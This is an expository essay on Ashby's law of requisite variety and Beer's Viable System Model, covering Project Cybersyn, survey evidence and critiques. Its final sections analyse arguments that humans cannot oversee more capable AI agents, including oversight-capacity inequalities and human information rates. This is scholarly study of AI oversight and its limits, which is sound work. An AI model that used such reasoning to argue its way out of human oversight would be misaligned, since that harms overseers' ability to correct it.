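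His example was again a water bath, this time with three disturbances that each need a different response. A series of 400 disturbances can take 3⁴⁰⁰ forms. An owner who works the heater by hand has to choose one of three settings 400 times, which amounts to 634 bits. The owner could instead get a thermostat that always gives the same disturbance the same response. With three disturbances and three settings, such a thermostat can follow only 3³ = 27 possible rules, so the owner needs 4.75 bits to choose the right one, and the thermostat then makes all 400 choices.

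The thermostat still needs 634 bits of information about the disturbances, but it gets them from the bath, just as the air-conditioners in Ashby's two thousand rooms got theirs from the air. Ashby compared this supplementation to a crane, which lets its driver lift a heavy load with energy from coal or oil. He described the basic type of amplifier as a boy who can lift big weights because his father lifts them for him.

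Making a thermostat takes more selection than choosing a rule, because somebody has to select and assemble its parts. Ashby supposed that making one takes 1,000 bits of selection, and that the bath it controls needs 100 corrections a day of one bit each. Over a year the thermostat makes 36,500 bits of corrections, about 36 times the selection needed to make it. The corrections exceed that amount only after ten days, so it would be easier to control the bath by hand if it were needed for just a week.

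Ashby thought that mammals develop in a similar way. Their genes have a limited capacity to specify responses, so they build a few basic regulators, which then use experience to develop a much larger one in the cerebral cortex. The environment supplies the additional information. Ashby also argued that solving problems largely means selecting the right item from a set, so people might be able to amplify intelligence too. He suggested building a regulator with more than human capacity to deal with society's problems. Some proposals for overseeing AI systems now rely on similar amplifiers.

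His argument assumes that the disturbances repeat, or at least follow a pattern that the new regulator can use, and that somebody can recognize a suitable regulator. In another of Ashby's examples, an owner protects an apparatus from rapid changes in the mains voltage by choosing a stabilizer from a catalogue that also offers a television set and a frequency changer. Ashby assumed that the owner can make this choice. An owner who cannot tell the three apart has one chance in three of getting the stabilizer.

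Someone who cannot judge a regulator's design may be able to judge its results. Ashby described machines that reject arrangements until they reach a good one and then keep it. Trying the 27 thermostat rules in random order, without repeats, would take 14 trials on average. With ten disturbances and ten settings, there are ten billion rules, far too many to try one by one. But the owner could find the right setting for each disturbance separately in at most 100 trials. This assumes that the owner can tell which disturbance caused a bad result and that no bad result is disastrous.

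A trial also shows only how a regulator handles the disturbances that occur during it. If a new specialist mishandles one request in a thousand, a manager who checks 100 requests will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time.

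## The Viable System Model and the evidence for it

Beer's Viable System Model consists of five functions, and the channels between them, that he believed every organization needs to survive. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) traced it to 1947, when he became an army psychologist in charge of 180 illiterate young soldiers. The unit as a whole seemed to behave like the individuals in it, and he began to look for rules that held for both. He continued this work in the steel industry, where he mapped a model of the brain onto a company that made steel rods.

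Beer used "viable" to mean capable of independent existence. He claimed that the five functions are necessary and sufficient for viability, so an organization that lacks one of them cannot last, and an organization in which all five work properly can.

### The five functions

Consider an invented company with four bakeries, each of which supplies the shops in its own town.

The bakeries and their managers are the company's operations, which Beer called System 1. They deal directly with suppliers and shops, and so absorb most of the variety that reaches the company, such as broken ovens, late flour and wet Saturdays with few customers. A bakery that loses some of this direct contact, for instance because head office takes over its sales, may no longer be able to operate.

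The bakeries also disturb each other. Two of them may want the company's only lorry at four in the morning. Coordination (System 2) absorbs this kind of variety through timetables, common standards and shared information, without anyone giving an order. Without it, the bakeries fight over resources, and solving a problem at one bakery creates a problem at another.

Internal control (System 3) makes decisions that a timetable cannot, such as which bakery gets the company's one new oven. It allocates money and staff, and holds the managers to agreed targets through the ordinary line of command. It also deals with the conflicts that coordination leaves unresolved. Schwaninger and Scheef (2016), in *A Test of the Viable System Model*, point out that the best result for the whole company often differs from what is best for each unit. Without internal control, each bakery would pursue its own best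 result.

Internal control depends on reports from the people being judged. A bakery may report little waste because its staff do not record the loaves they burn. Beer therefore added an audit channel, System 3*, through which managers occasionally inspect operations directly to check the reports, for example by counting the loaves in the bins.

Intelligence (System 4) deals with the outside world and the future. Its work would include a supermarket's plan to bake its own bread. It has its own link to the environment through market research and development work. Beer thought that managers often fail to see the need for it. When it is missing, the people responsible for policy tend to return to daily operations, because most of them came from there and know that work best. He compared a company without System 4 to a cat without a cerebrum, which kicks when prodded but cannot plan.

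Policy (System 5) determines what kind of company this is. It also follows discussions between the managers in internal control, who may want to repair the old ovens, and those in intelligence, who may want to switch to frozen dough. It settles only the disagreements they cannot resolve themselves. Without System 5, nobody can settle these disagreements or represent the company as a whole to a larger organization, such as a new owner.

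### Recursion and local autonomy

Each bakery needs the same five functions. It has teams at the ovens and the counter, a rota, a manager who allocates staff, somebody who watches the competition, and an idea of what sort of bakery it is. Beer called this recursion: "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". Recursion applies only to units that do the organization's work. The company's accounts department supports the bakeries, so it doesn't have to be viable by itself.

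Beer derived local autonomy from Ashby's law. Suppose a company has four bakeries, and each makes 50 independent decisions a day with four equally likely options per decision. That is 100 bits per bakery and 400 bits for the company. If the directors can make at most 40 bits of selection a day, they can dictate at most a tenth of the decisions, and the bakeries have to make the rest. On this argument, companies need local autonomy because the centre has limited capacity, regardless of anyone's views on freedom at work.

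Autonomy has limits too, because the bakeries share a lorry, a bank account and a name. Companies assure the firms they take over that their independence will be preserved. Beer called these assurances "poppycock", because a unit always loses some of its variety by belonging to a larger company. He added that a parent company that left a new subsidiary's variety intact would risk a reverse takeover.

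Ashby's law supports only part of the model. It implies that somebody must select the responses the centre cannot select, but not that there must be five functions. Beer accepted that the number was arbitrary and depended on how he had divided the subject. He also laid down axioms stating that certain varieties are equal, for example those of internal control and intelligence. These axioms go beyond Ashby's law, as does his principle that varieties tend to become equal.

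Ashby doubted whether the law could be used to compare whole blocks of variety, such as a management and its market, and preferred to apply it to channel capacity. Beer answered with an example from Ashby's own profession. Psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, and better communication would not give them more treatments. Beer was right, since Ashby's counting theorem limits the responses as well as the information. But the theorem also requires an outcome table. Beer treated a company's table as a black box that nobody can inspect, so nobody can check how often outcomes repeat in its columns or how many responses the company needs.

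### Alarms that bypass levels

Each level of an organization filters the information it passes upwards and may remove something urgent. Beer therefore added alarm signals, which he called algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

The alarms depend on three figures for each activity. Suppose a bakery makes 6,000 loaves a day, could make 8,000 with its present equipment, and could make 10,000 if the company removed a bottleneck. Beer called these figures actuality, capability and potentiality. Productivity is 6,000/8,000 = 0.75, latency is 8,000/10,000 = 0.8, and overall performance is their product, 0.6. The ratios have no units, so managers can compare the bakery's performance with that of a lorry fleet.

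If a ratio moves well outside its usual range, the bakery's manager gets an alarm. If the manager does not resolve the problem within an agreed time, the alarm goes to the next level. Unusually good results also trigger signals, because other units may be able to copy them.

The delay protects the manager's autonomy and also removes most false alarms. Suppose the company tracks 200 ratios, and each leaves its usual range by chance one day in a hundred. The bakeries then get two false alarms a day on average. If only ratios that are out of range two days in a row reach the directors, and the days are independent, the directors get a false alarm about once in 50 days. But they also hear about a real emergency a day late.

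### Diagnosing the bakery company

Suppose the company's profits are falling even though all four bakeries have good managers. A consultant who uses Beer's model first decides which level to examine, here the company as a whole, and then lists its operations, which are the four bakeries. The transport department is not on the list because it only serves the bakeries.

The consultant then asks who performs each of the other functions and through which channel. The drivers have no timetable, so they phone the managing director every morning to settle who gets the lorry. This takes up the director's mornings. Nobody else is responsible for watching the market, so the company has missed the supermarket's plans. The bakeries themselves supply all the figures for waste.

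The lorry problem explains one of the others, though it looks like the least important. The director, who is responsible for policy, is busy with coordination and has no time to notice that the company lacks an intelligence function. A timetable would free the director's mornings, and the company could then give somebody a day a week to study the market and arrange occasional unannounced counts of waste.

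Beer wrote that an experienced user of the model can identify about half a dozen causes of concern in a real organization within a day or so. A good consultant who had never heard of it might also suggest a similar timetable. To find out what the model adds, we would need two groups of consultants to diagnose the same firms, one using the model and one not.

### Project Cybersyn

Beer's largest application was in Chile, where Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalizing companies faster than it could learn to manage them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, invited Beer to help. Their project, Cybersyn, had four parts:

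- Cybernet, a network of telex machines that connected factories with Santiago
- Cyberstride, software that checked production figures for unusual changes and raised alarms
- CHECO, a simulation of the Chilean economy
- an operations room with seven swivel chairs, where officials could view charts and make decisions together.

The factories had no computers, so their staff sent figures by telex to Santiago, where operators entered them into a mainframe. The telex network was the most successful part of the project. Cyberstride processed figures from some of the factories, while CHECO remained an experiment. The team finished a prototype of the operations room around the end of 1972, but the government never ran the economy from it.

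In October 1972, truck owners went on strike against the government, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Flores and his colleagues used the telex network to find out which factories were short of materials, which roads were open and where trucks were still available. A central command post passed this information on to others handling matters such as transport, industry and energy. By common accounts, the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. It gave the government more information about the disturbances, and the government responded to them with the trucks and drivers that remained loyal.

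People disagree about how much this helped. Beer and some of his Chilean colleagues thought the network had been vital to the government's survival. But volunteers also moved goods, workers kept factories open, and the strike ended in November only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The historian Eden Medina, whose *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is the fullest account of the project, credits the telex network rather than the software or the operations room. Even if the telex network was useful, that is weak evidence for Beer's model, because any government would have wanted one during such a strike.

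Another dispute is about who was in control. Critics at the time saw a plan to run a country by computer. But Beer designed the alarms to give each factory time to solve its own problems first, and he wanted workers to take part. Medina found that the engineers who modelled the factories dealt mainly with managers and gave workers little say. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could see whether it would improve production.

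### Surveys and other tests

Schwaninger and Scheef surveyed managers and entrepreneurs at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, and collected 261 usable questionnaires. Forty questions asked about the five functions, for example whether the company regularly checked its strategy against external developments. The researchers could not measure viability directly, so they used ratings of the company's culture, on scales such as open to closed and modest to arrogant.

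The table shows how strongly each function was associated with a more "viable" culture, after adjusting for the other four functions and the firm's size and age:

| Function | All 261 firms | 181 firms with 50 or more people | 80 smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 0.154 | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| Coordination | 0.206 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| Internal control | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.190 |
| Intelligence | 0.131 | 0.163 | 0.092 |
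| Policy | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.304 |

In the full sample, four functions had a statistically significant positive association with culture. Internal control did not, and in the smaller firms its association was significantly negative. Schwaninger and Scheef suggest that their questions did not cover the forms central management now takes, such as teams and networks. Overlap between the functions may also have contributed. Taken alone, internal control had a positive correlation of 0.4 with culture, but it was also closely correlated with coordination, intelligence and policy, so its separate effect is hard to estimate. The survey provides no separate evidence for the audit channel, because the data did not distinguish it from internal control.

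The survey did not measure variety. The hypothesis closest to Beer's idea of balance was that large differences between a firm's five ratings would reduce its viability, and the data did not support it. The same person rated both the functions and the culture of each firm, so much of the association could have come from managers with a high opinion of their company rating both highly. Schwaninger and Scheef also tried three financial indicators, but the results were inconclusive.

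They conclude that the study "strongly corroborates" the model, but it could hardly have tested whether the five functions are necessary or sufficient. That would have required data on failed firms, and everyone at the congress came from a firm that still existed. In a count of 353 organizations, which is more than the analysis used, 212 had no function rated above 3 on a five-point scale, and none had all five above 3. The firms in the survey were 53 years old on average, so firms can last a long time without being strong in all five functions. This does not refute Beer's claim, because a function with a low rating may still be good enough.

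Schwaninger and Scheef describe two earlier dissertations on other kinds of organization. In 2006 Cristina Crisan Tran surveyed start-ups and obtained 104 completed questionnaires. Her results were mixed, although intelligence had a significant positive effect. Her respondents had difficulty distinguishing internal control, intelligence and policy, perhaps because the same few people do all three in a young firm. In 2005 B. Frost studied communities of practice, groups of employees who share knowledge about their work, at the engineering company Siemens. He found a strong correlation between Beer's functions and how long the communities lasted. Survival is a better measure of viability than culture, but Schwaninger and Scheef say that both dissertations had too little data.

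Other researchers have tested the underlying law rather than Beer's five functions. In *Models, information, and systems viability*, De Raadt (1988) started from the idea that how much information a system needs depends on how uncertain and complex its environment is and how successful the system has to be. This resembles the entropy form of Ashby's law. He tested hypotheses based on this idea with data from insurance agents. He also intended the hypotheses to apply to groups, organizations and whole societies, but data about one occupation cannot establish that they do.

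Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *Requisite Variety and Firm Performance*, criticize earlier tests for measuring how much variety firms had but not whether it was the variety they required. Variety of the wrong kind does not help. Their study of 174 software companies that had gone public looked at the effects of requisite variety on innovation, performance and noticing risks.

Most of the published support for Beer's model comes from case studies. In *Design for viable organizations*, Schwaninger (2006) uses a range of cases to argue that the model has enormous diagnostic power, and *Five experiences with the viable system model* draws on more than 100 consulting and training projects at a firm in St Gallen. But Schwaninger and Scheef knew of no published report of a failed application. Some attempts probably failed and went unpublished, so we cannot estimate a success rate from the published cases.

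### Purpose, power and a model that fits everything

The Swiss systems theorist Werner Ulrich objected in the early 1980s that Beer's cybernetics deals with how to control an organization and neglects whose purposes the control serves. A secret police, for example, could perform all five of the model's functions very well. According to Schwaninger and Scheef, Ulrich believed that this way of thinking dominates people and takes away their ability to act for themselves.

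Beer replied to critics that different observers attribute different purposes to an organization, and that "the model does not create the problems that it makes explicit". He often told how he had assumed that Allende was Chile's policy function, until Allende told him that it was the people. The story supports Ulrich as much as Beer, because the model has a place for whoever decides on policy but cannot be used to work out who that should be. Beer himself noted that a "gang of thugs" took over the presidency in 1973.

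Some critics objected that people have free will. Beer answered that people also accept constraints when they take on a role, and may leave if the system oppresses them. He added that their departure makes no difference to the system unless they are irreplaceable, which is true of the system's survival but doesn't address Ulrich's concern with the people in it.

Michael Jackson, a British systems scholar, assessed the model more favourably. He valued how it spreads control throughout an organization instead of concentrating it at the top. But he thought it was much less useful for understanding culture and politics or for helping people agree on a purpose, and that autocratic managers could misuse it.

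Critics have also called the model too general. A biologist, Richard Foss, found the five functions in cells, annual plants and honeybee colonies, which Beer counted as a success. However, the functions may be informal and one person may perform several, so a determined analyst can find all five in almost anything that has survived, and can usually find one that was too weak in anything that has failed. Beer answered a related objection, that every existing organization is viable by definition, by pointing out that an existing organization may be close to collapse. The model can therefore be tested only if someone rates the functions first and then waits to see which organizations survive.

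Such questions are harder to settle without measurements. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls applications of the law to human institutions "more art than science". The Viable System Model also doesn't specify how to divide work between units, so Achterbergh and Vriens (2011), in *Cybernetically sound organizational structures II*, relate it to the Dutch organization theorist Ulbo de Sitter's design theory, which addresses that problem.

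### Groups of AI agents

Recent writers have applied the model to AI systems that act on their own or in groups. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025) uses it to discuss agents for Factorio, a video game in which players build and run automated factories. The lowest level needs only enough variety for its own machines, while a higher level plans for changing requirements. The paper points out that maintaining variety uses resources. A factory with spare generators can survive a breakdown, but the resources spent on them could have increased production. The policy function has to decide between the efficiency favoured by internal control and the flexibility favoured by intelligence.

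*Pathways to AGI* (2026) uses the Viable System Model to argue that a very capable AI model is not yet a viable whole. It suggests that artificial general intelligence, or something close to it, might come from many nested viable components rather than one large model. Beer's argument for autonomy applies here too, because no central agent could process enough variety to direct everything the other agents do.

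These are arguments by analogy, and a group of agents might do just as well with another structure. But Beer's claims would be easier to test on agents than on companies. Researchers could log every message and action, introduce the same breakdowns into many copies of a factory, and remove one function at a time. They could also count the disturbances and responses, which nobody has managed to do for a real firm.

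## Is the law a tautology or a real constraint?

Ashby's law faces the same complaint as Beer's model, that nothing could count against it. Ashby partly agreed, writing that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and that no new device or electronic circuit could overturn it. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot.

A theorem can be useful even if nothing could refute it, so the more serious objection is to how people apply this one. If a regulator succeeds with very few responses, a defender of the law can reply that the disturbances differed less than they seemed to, or that the system absorbed some of them. If a regulator with many responses fails, the defender can reply that the law doesn't guarantee success. These replies make the law fit every possible result, so anyone who applies it to a company learns nothing beyond their own assumptions.

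Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology". He argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it. The theorem is true only of outcome tables that meet its conditions, so phenomena can contradict the belief that every real case of control has such a table without contradicting the theorem itself. Dewhurst warns that this belief may lead engineers to miss options when they design controllers, though he accepts that the law offers one strategy among others. In 1986, the management scholar Milan Zeleny had asked whether the law applied to human systems at all.

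Some of the confusion about the law comes from careless citation. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of a 1968 paper by Ashby, says that many references to the law distort it or have almost no connection to what he wrote.

### Ashby's defence

Ashby's main defence was that a law "trite in the simple cases" can still guide people where intuition fails, a point he had illustrated with Hitler's Germany. He also compared cybernetics to geometry, which has its own theorems and does not depend on the shapes of objects on earth. He hoped cybernetics would first establish what is achievable, because many earlier investigations had probably attempted the impossible.

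A machine with 30 valves, each either stuck or free, can have 2³⁰ different patterns of stuck valves, or about 1.07 billion. If each pattern needs its own repair procedure, a manual with 10,000 procedures covers fewer than one pattern in 100,000. This follows from arithmetic alone, but few people would guess that such a thick manual would be nearly useless.

Now suppose a mechanic can free each valve separately. Thirty procedures are enough, because the mechanic can combine them in 2³⁰ ways. Both answers agree with the theorem. Which is right depends on whether the valves affect each other, and somebody has to inspect the machine to find out.

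### The theorem, its application and the advice

Arguments about the law often mix up three claims:

- **Theorem:** if there are r disturbances and c responses, and no outcome occurs more than k times in a column of the table, at least r/(k × c) different outcomes must occur.
- **Application:** a particular machine or company has such a table, with particular values of r, c and k.
- **Advice:** its owners should add responses, or remove disturbances.

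An experiment can test only whether the theorem applies to a particular system. For the water bath, we could hold the heater at each setting in turn, apply the three disturbances one at a time and record the temperatures. If the three temperatures differ at every setting, no column of the table contains a repeat, so a thermostat with only two settings cannot bring the bath to the same temperature after every disturbance. If one did, we would doubt the table rather than the theorem, just as a surveyor who measures a triangle with angles adding up to 183° suspects the instrument. The table might be wrong because somebody had been closing the window, for example.

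The theorem gives the fewest responses that could deal with a given list of disturbances. It does not show that further responses are worth the resources they require, which depends partly on our goals. Principia Cybernetica Web argues that we should always try to maximize a system's internal variety because the system may face unlimited disturbances, but this does not follow from the theorem.

Berrisford gives an example of variety that nobody needs. A government records every citizen as rich or poor and as communist or capitalist, but acts only when somebody becomes a rich communist. It distinguishes four states but needs only two. He adds that data nobody uses are often of poor quality.

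*Self-organisation in human dynamics* (2002) objects that the law invites managers to suppress or eliminate variety to manage it. Managers may well read it that way, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer removing disturbances to adding responses. Ashby thought that taking in variety could be useful. Animals explore out of play or curiosity, taking in more variety than they immediately need, because information about disturbances helps them block the rest. Forbidding staff to report problems reduces the information a manager receives without removing the problems.

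Researchers can test whether firms that follow the advice do better, as some surveys have tried to do. Such a test concerns how the theorem is applied to particular firms in their circumstances, and it cannot confirm or refute the theorem itself.

### Two heater settings and endless weather

A room thermostat has only two responses, heater on and heater off, but the weather can vary endlessly. If the law requires a different response for every disturbance, thermostats should not work.

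Suppose a heater that is always on keeps a room 30 degrees warmer than the air outside, and the outside temperature ranges from −10 to 20 °C, which gives 61 disturbances in steps of half a degree. With the heater always on, the room settles at a different temperature for each disturbance, so the thermostat's success can't be explained by different disturbances leading to the same room temperature.

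The width of the acceptable range partly explains this. If any temperature from 19 to 21 °C is acceptable, the range includes five half-degree values, and the theorem requires at least 61/5 = 12.2 levels of heating, so 13. Two constant levels are far too few, because a heater that is always on works only when it is −10 to −9 °C outside, and one that is always off works only when it is 19 to 20 °C outside.

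The rest of the variety comes from choosing repeatedly. A thermostat that can switch the heater on or off every minute can run it for any whole number of minutes from 0 to 60 each hour, which gives 61 average levels of heating. At 5 °C outside, for example, the heater runs half the time.

This works only because the room changes temperature slowly. If it moves a tenth of the remaining way to its final temperature each hour, it changes by less than a tenth of a degree in a minute, and the short periods of heating average out. The thermostat would fail with the same two responses if it could switch the heating on or off only once a day. A room that started at 20 °C on a day when it was 5 °C outside would end the day at about 6 °C with the heating off or 34 °C with it on.

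*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a heating system that lacks requisite variety because it is too weak to heat a room during a blizzard. When it is −20 °C outside, the heater in our example can warm the room only to 10 °C. The room needs a more powerful heater. Adding a hundred settings between off and full, or making decisions more often, would not help, because no acceptable temperature occurs in the blizzard's row of the table. "Too little variety" is a confusing name for this problem, since a person could add a lot of variety without solving it.

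### A lid on the water bath

A lid protects a water bath from draughts, although it has no sensor and makes no choices. If ten draughts of different strengths would each cool an open bath by a different amount, but none of them changes the temperature when the lid is on, then one response has dealt with ten disturbances.

The theorem allows for the lid, even though the lid refutes Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety, if the slogan is taken literally. With the lid on, the column contains the same temperature ten times, so k is 10 and the lower bound is 10/(10 × 1) = 1 outcome. The acceptable set could be as narrow as we like, and the example involves no series of choices over time.

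Ashby may have encouraged the confusion himself. He described the tortoise's shell and the fencer's parrying as two ways of blocking variety that are "fundamentally the same" on closer examination. They have the same effect on the outcome, but for a designer they are different solutions. An engineer who remembers only the slogan might buy a heater with more settings when a lid would have been cheaper.

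Buffering like the lid's can also become an excuse for any apparent failure of the law. Suppose a system faces 64 disturbances, its regulator has four responses, and only two outcomes ever occur. Without buffering, there should be at least 64/4 = 16 outcomes. A defender of the law can always say that buffering must have made each outcome occur eight times in a column, because 64/(8 × 4) = 2. This explains nothing if the only evidence for the eight repetitions is that the regulator succeeded.

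We can measure buffering separately by fixing the response and varying the disturbance. Suppose each outcome occurs only twice in every column. The minimum is then 64/(2 × 4) = 8 outcomes, yet only two occur. The theorem and the measurements together show that the description is missing something, such as a fifth response or a second regulator.

### A dam

A dam can keep a river steady however irregularly it rains upstream. Suppose between 0 and 100 units of water flow into its reservoir each day, with an average of 40. The dam always releases 40, so nobody chooses a response. As long as the reservoir is neither full nor empty, every inflow leads to the same flow downstream, so every entry in the column is the same.

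Unlike the lid, the reservoir stops buffering once it is full. If it has room for another 600 units, ten days of the heaviest inflow fill it, and then the excess spills over. From that day on, different inflows above 40 units produce different flows downstream. Whether outcomes repeat therefore depends on how full the reservoir was at the start. Ashby would have counted that starting level as part of the disturbance.

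The table also changes if somebody cares about a different outcome. Berrisford imagines two people who look after the same lake. One wants to keep the water level between two limits, and the other to maintain the populations of several species. If we apply the first person's goal to our reservoir, the table no longer has any repeats, because with a constant release each total inflow over ten days leads to a different level. These totals can be anything from 0 to 1,000 units.

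Suppose the acceptable levels form a band that holds 120 units of water. Each total release then works for a range of inflows 120 units wide, so the keeper needs at least nine different totals, because 1,000/120 is about 8.3. A gate with only two positions can provide eleven totals over ten daily choices if it releases nothing when closed and 100 units a day when open. The keeper can stay within the band by opening the gate only on days when the inflow would otherwise push the water above the band.

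The reservoir steadies the river by buffering alone, but a keeper who controls the level needs a fairly wide range of acceptable levels and has to make a series of choices. The keeper cannot hold both the level and the river steady, because any water that does not go downstream stays behind the dam.

### Counting by the responses needed

In all three examples, the list of disturbances came before the number of responses. People who apply the law often work the other way round and count two disturbances as different only if they need different responses. The law is then true by definition. If "ten disturbances" means ten that each need their own response, a regulator needs ten responses to handle them.

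Bar-Yam says the law follows from the assumption that each state of the environment must be matched to a different state of the system. That assumption leaves almost nothing to prove. Ashby's premise was about repeats in the columns of a table, so a reader can check it without first deciding what the regulator needs.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam are right to count only environmental behaviours that require distinct responses, but the hard part is identifying them. Gershenson writes that a robot that handles four types of screw needs enough variety for six situations if it has to manage two more types. That is true if each type needs different treatment. If the two new types share a bin and a screwdriver, five responses are enough.

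Berrisford asks whether a room has 100 states because the scale on the wall runs from 0 to 100 °C, and whether it would have more in Fahrenheit. He answers that the thermostat distinguishes only two states because it has only two actions. If we count states this way, every controller has exactly as many responses as it needs, even a thermostat that is failing in a blizzard.

The count can also vary with the purpose. If each of a million citizens can be in any of Berrisford's four states, the nation has 4^1,000,000 possible states, or two million bits of variety. A government that cares only about the number of rich communists has to distinguish at most 1,000,001 possibilities, or about 20 bits. Neither figure is wrong, and the law doesn't specify which to use.

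Counting the disturbances that need different responses may underestimate the minimum number of responses required, even when we know exactly which disturbances those are. Suppose one guest drinks tea or coffee, another coffee or cocoa, and a third tea or cocoa. Any two of them could have the same drink, so no two guests need different drinks and the count is one. But no single drink suits all three, so the host needs at least two.

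The same circularity can affect the count of responses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. A heater with ten settings has an effective variety of two if its thermostat uses only two of them. The paper applies Ashby's law to effective variety, which makes sense if somebody measures that variety by recording what the system does. But if a system loses control and an analyst concludes from this alone that its effective variety was too low, the law is again true by definition.

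### Counts that do not depend on the regulator

Like Ashby's law, the data-rate theorem is a mathematical result, but the minimum data rate it sets depends on how the system behaves without control. For the one-metre pendulum, that rate is 4.5 bits per second.

Suppose an inventor tells an engineer that a link carrying three bits per second is enough to balance this pendulum. If the pendulum stays up, the engineer cannot save the theorem by counting the disturbances differently. There must be a measurement error or a physical cause, such as a stiff joint that slows the fall or a second sensor that bypasses the link, and the engineer can check for both.

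Designers can also determine a count by making the rules themselves. For example, the outcome table for correcting binary digits is known from the start. For an existing physical system, they can get the count by holding the response constant and varying the disturbances, as with the water bath.

Lowe and Tinker (1976), in *The Architecture of Requisite Variety*, tried to turn a cybernetic model of management control in organizations into a set of "observables", with a range of instruments to measure them. In a simple version for a support desk, people who do not know which answers the desk has would sort a sample of requests by the answer each customer needs. If several of them agree, the company has a count of the different answers needed that does not depend on the desk's success. It can then predict how many requests the desk will fail to solve.

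Such counts are unreliable in human systems for two reasons. First, people respond to the regulator. When a tax office closes twenty loopholes, accountants soon look for a twenty-first, whereas the list of moves in Ashby's game never changes. This is a good reason to share Zeleny's doubt. Second, as Berrisford points out, several controllers often act on the same thing. Teachers and parents both regulate a child, sometimes towards different ends, so anyone counting the teachers' responses has to decide whether the parents' actions are additional responses or additional disturbances.

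If a system did not fit his scheme, Ashby recommended redrawing the boundaries between disturbance, regulator and table until it did. This is reasonable when an engineer is describing a system before testing it, but redrawing the boundaries after the results are in allows the scheme to fit anything.

### What to specify

Before the law can rule anything out, its user has to specify:

- the outcome, how finely to measure it, and which values are acceptable
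- the disturbances, and whether they may change in reply to the regulator
- who or what belongs to the regulator, and which responses it can really make
- how often the regulator can choose, and how soon the outcome has to be acceptable
- what the regulator knows about the disturbance when it chooses
- how often different disturbances lead to the same outcome when the response stays fixed.

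## The argument that humans cannot oversee more capable AI

Some writers use Ashby's law to argue that people cannot oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. They treat the systems' actions as the disturbances and the human overseers as the regulator. If the overseers cannot vary their responses enough to match the actions, some effects will fall outside the acceptable set.

*The Queen's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, claims that Ashby's law "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". A commenter asked how this follows from a theorem about a game with a limited number of moves, and how capability relates to variety. One possible answer uses Ashby's conclusion that a regulator can do no more than its communication channel allows. In a world full of advanced AI systems, people can block only the disturbances they can find out about and respond to.

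Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, make a fuller argument about companies that run many AI agents. They argue that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", because the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their autonomy and the tools they can use, while human cognitive variety stays fixed.

We can reconstruct the argument as follows:

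1. To oversee AI systems is to regulate their effects. The systems' actions are the disturbances, and the overseers choose the responses.
2. Apart from buffering, a regulator can remove no more variety from the outcomes than it has in its responses, and no more than its information about the disturbances allows.
3. More capable AI systems produce more varied disturbances, or produce them faster.
4. The differences between these disturbances matter, so they need different responses.
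5. People can take in and act on only a limited amount of information, and this amount does not grow as AI systems improve.
6. Above some level of capability, people therefore cannot keep the outcomes within the acceptable set.

Only the second premise is Ashby's theorem. The other premises are claims about people and AI systems, and any of them could be false.

### Matching overseers to agents

Telukunta and colleagues want to turn the law into a condition that a company can test. They write it first with entropies:

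H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system. But the right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which can never exceed H(O), so every oversight system meets this condition. Even a supervisor who ignores the agents and tosses coins meets it, because H(A|O) then equals H(A) and the right-hand side is zero.

Overseers can fail to satisfy the inequality I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − K − log₂ g, derived earlier from Ashby's entropy law. They need enough information about the agents' behaviour to cover all the variation that the system does not absorb and the acceptable set does not tolerate, and the supervisor with the coins has no information about that behaviour.

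Their second condition is

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents),

where G is the gain from aids such as automatic sorting of alerts, summaries and AI-assisted supervision. They require it to hold when the agents' variety is at its peak, because an average would hide the moments when overseers are overwhelmed.

The gain G that a company needs depends on the unit it uses to measure variety. Suppose its overseers can distinguish 1,024 situations and its agents can produce about a million (2²⁰). If the company counts situations, G must be 1,024. If it measures variety in bits, the overseers have 10 and the agents 20, so G must be 2. A company cannot use the condition to certify its oversight until it has chosen a unit and a way to measure the gain in that unit.

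Combinatorial growth also looks more alarming when variety is counted in possible combinations than in bits. Twenty agents that each choose between two actions have 2²⁰ possible combinations, or 20 bits, and so does a person who makes twenty yes-or-no decisions. The comparison depends on how many decisions each side can make in the same time.

Telukunta and colleagues see a particular danger in what they call the zero-touch deployment paradox. When a company automates the release of new agents, their number grows as fast as demand, but the company's oversight may not. A condition that held with 50 agents may then fail with 5,000, although no single agent has become more capable. They conclude only that people cannot oversee such fleets unaided.

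### Ten bits a second

Any estimate of how many agents one person can oversee depends on how fast people process information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, reports that Zheng and Meister surveyed many kinds of human behaviour and found a typical rate of about 10 bits a second. The rates for typing, movement, perception and memory were all of this order. The rate includes only information that changes the result of the task. For typing, this means the choice of keys but not variations in movement that produce the same text.

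Estimates for speech are somewhat higher. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites a finding by Coupé and colleagues that all human languages carry about 39 bits a second in their sounds. It also cites an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo of about 13 bits a second for words.

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once. The table shows how often a single overseer could make one yes-or-no decision for each agent, and how many overseers the company would need if every agent required one such decision a second:

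| Rate used | Bits per second | One overseer reaches each agent every | Overseers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in general | 10 | 50 minutes | 3,000 |
| Words in speech | 13 | 38 minutes | 2,308 |
| Sounds in speech | 39 | 13 minutes | 770 |

The company would need three times as many people to cover 24 hours in eight-hour shifts. The estimates differ by a factor of four, but according to all of them, one person is far too slow to make every decision for 30,000 agents.

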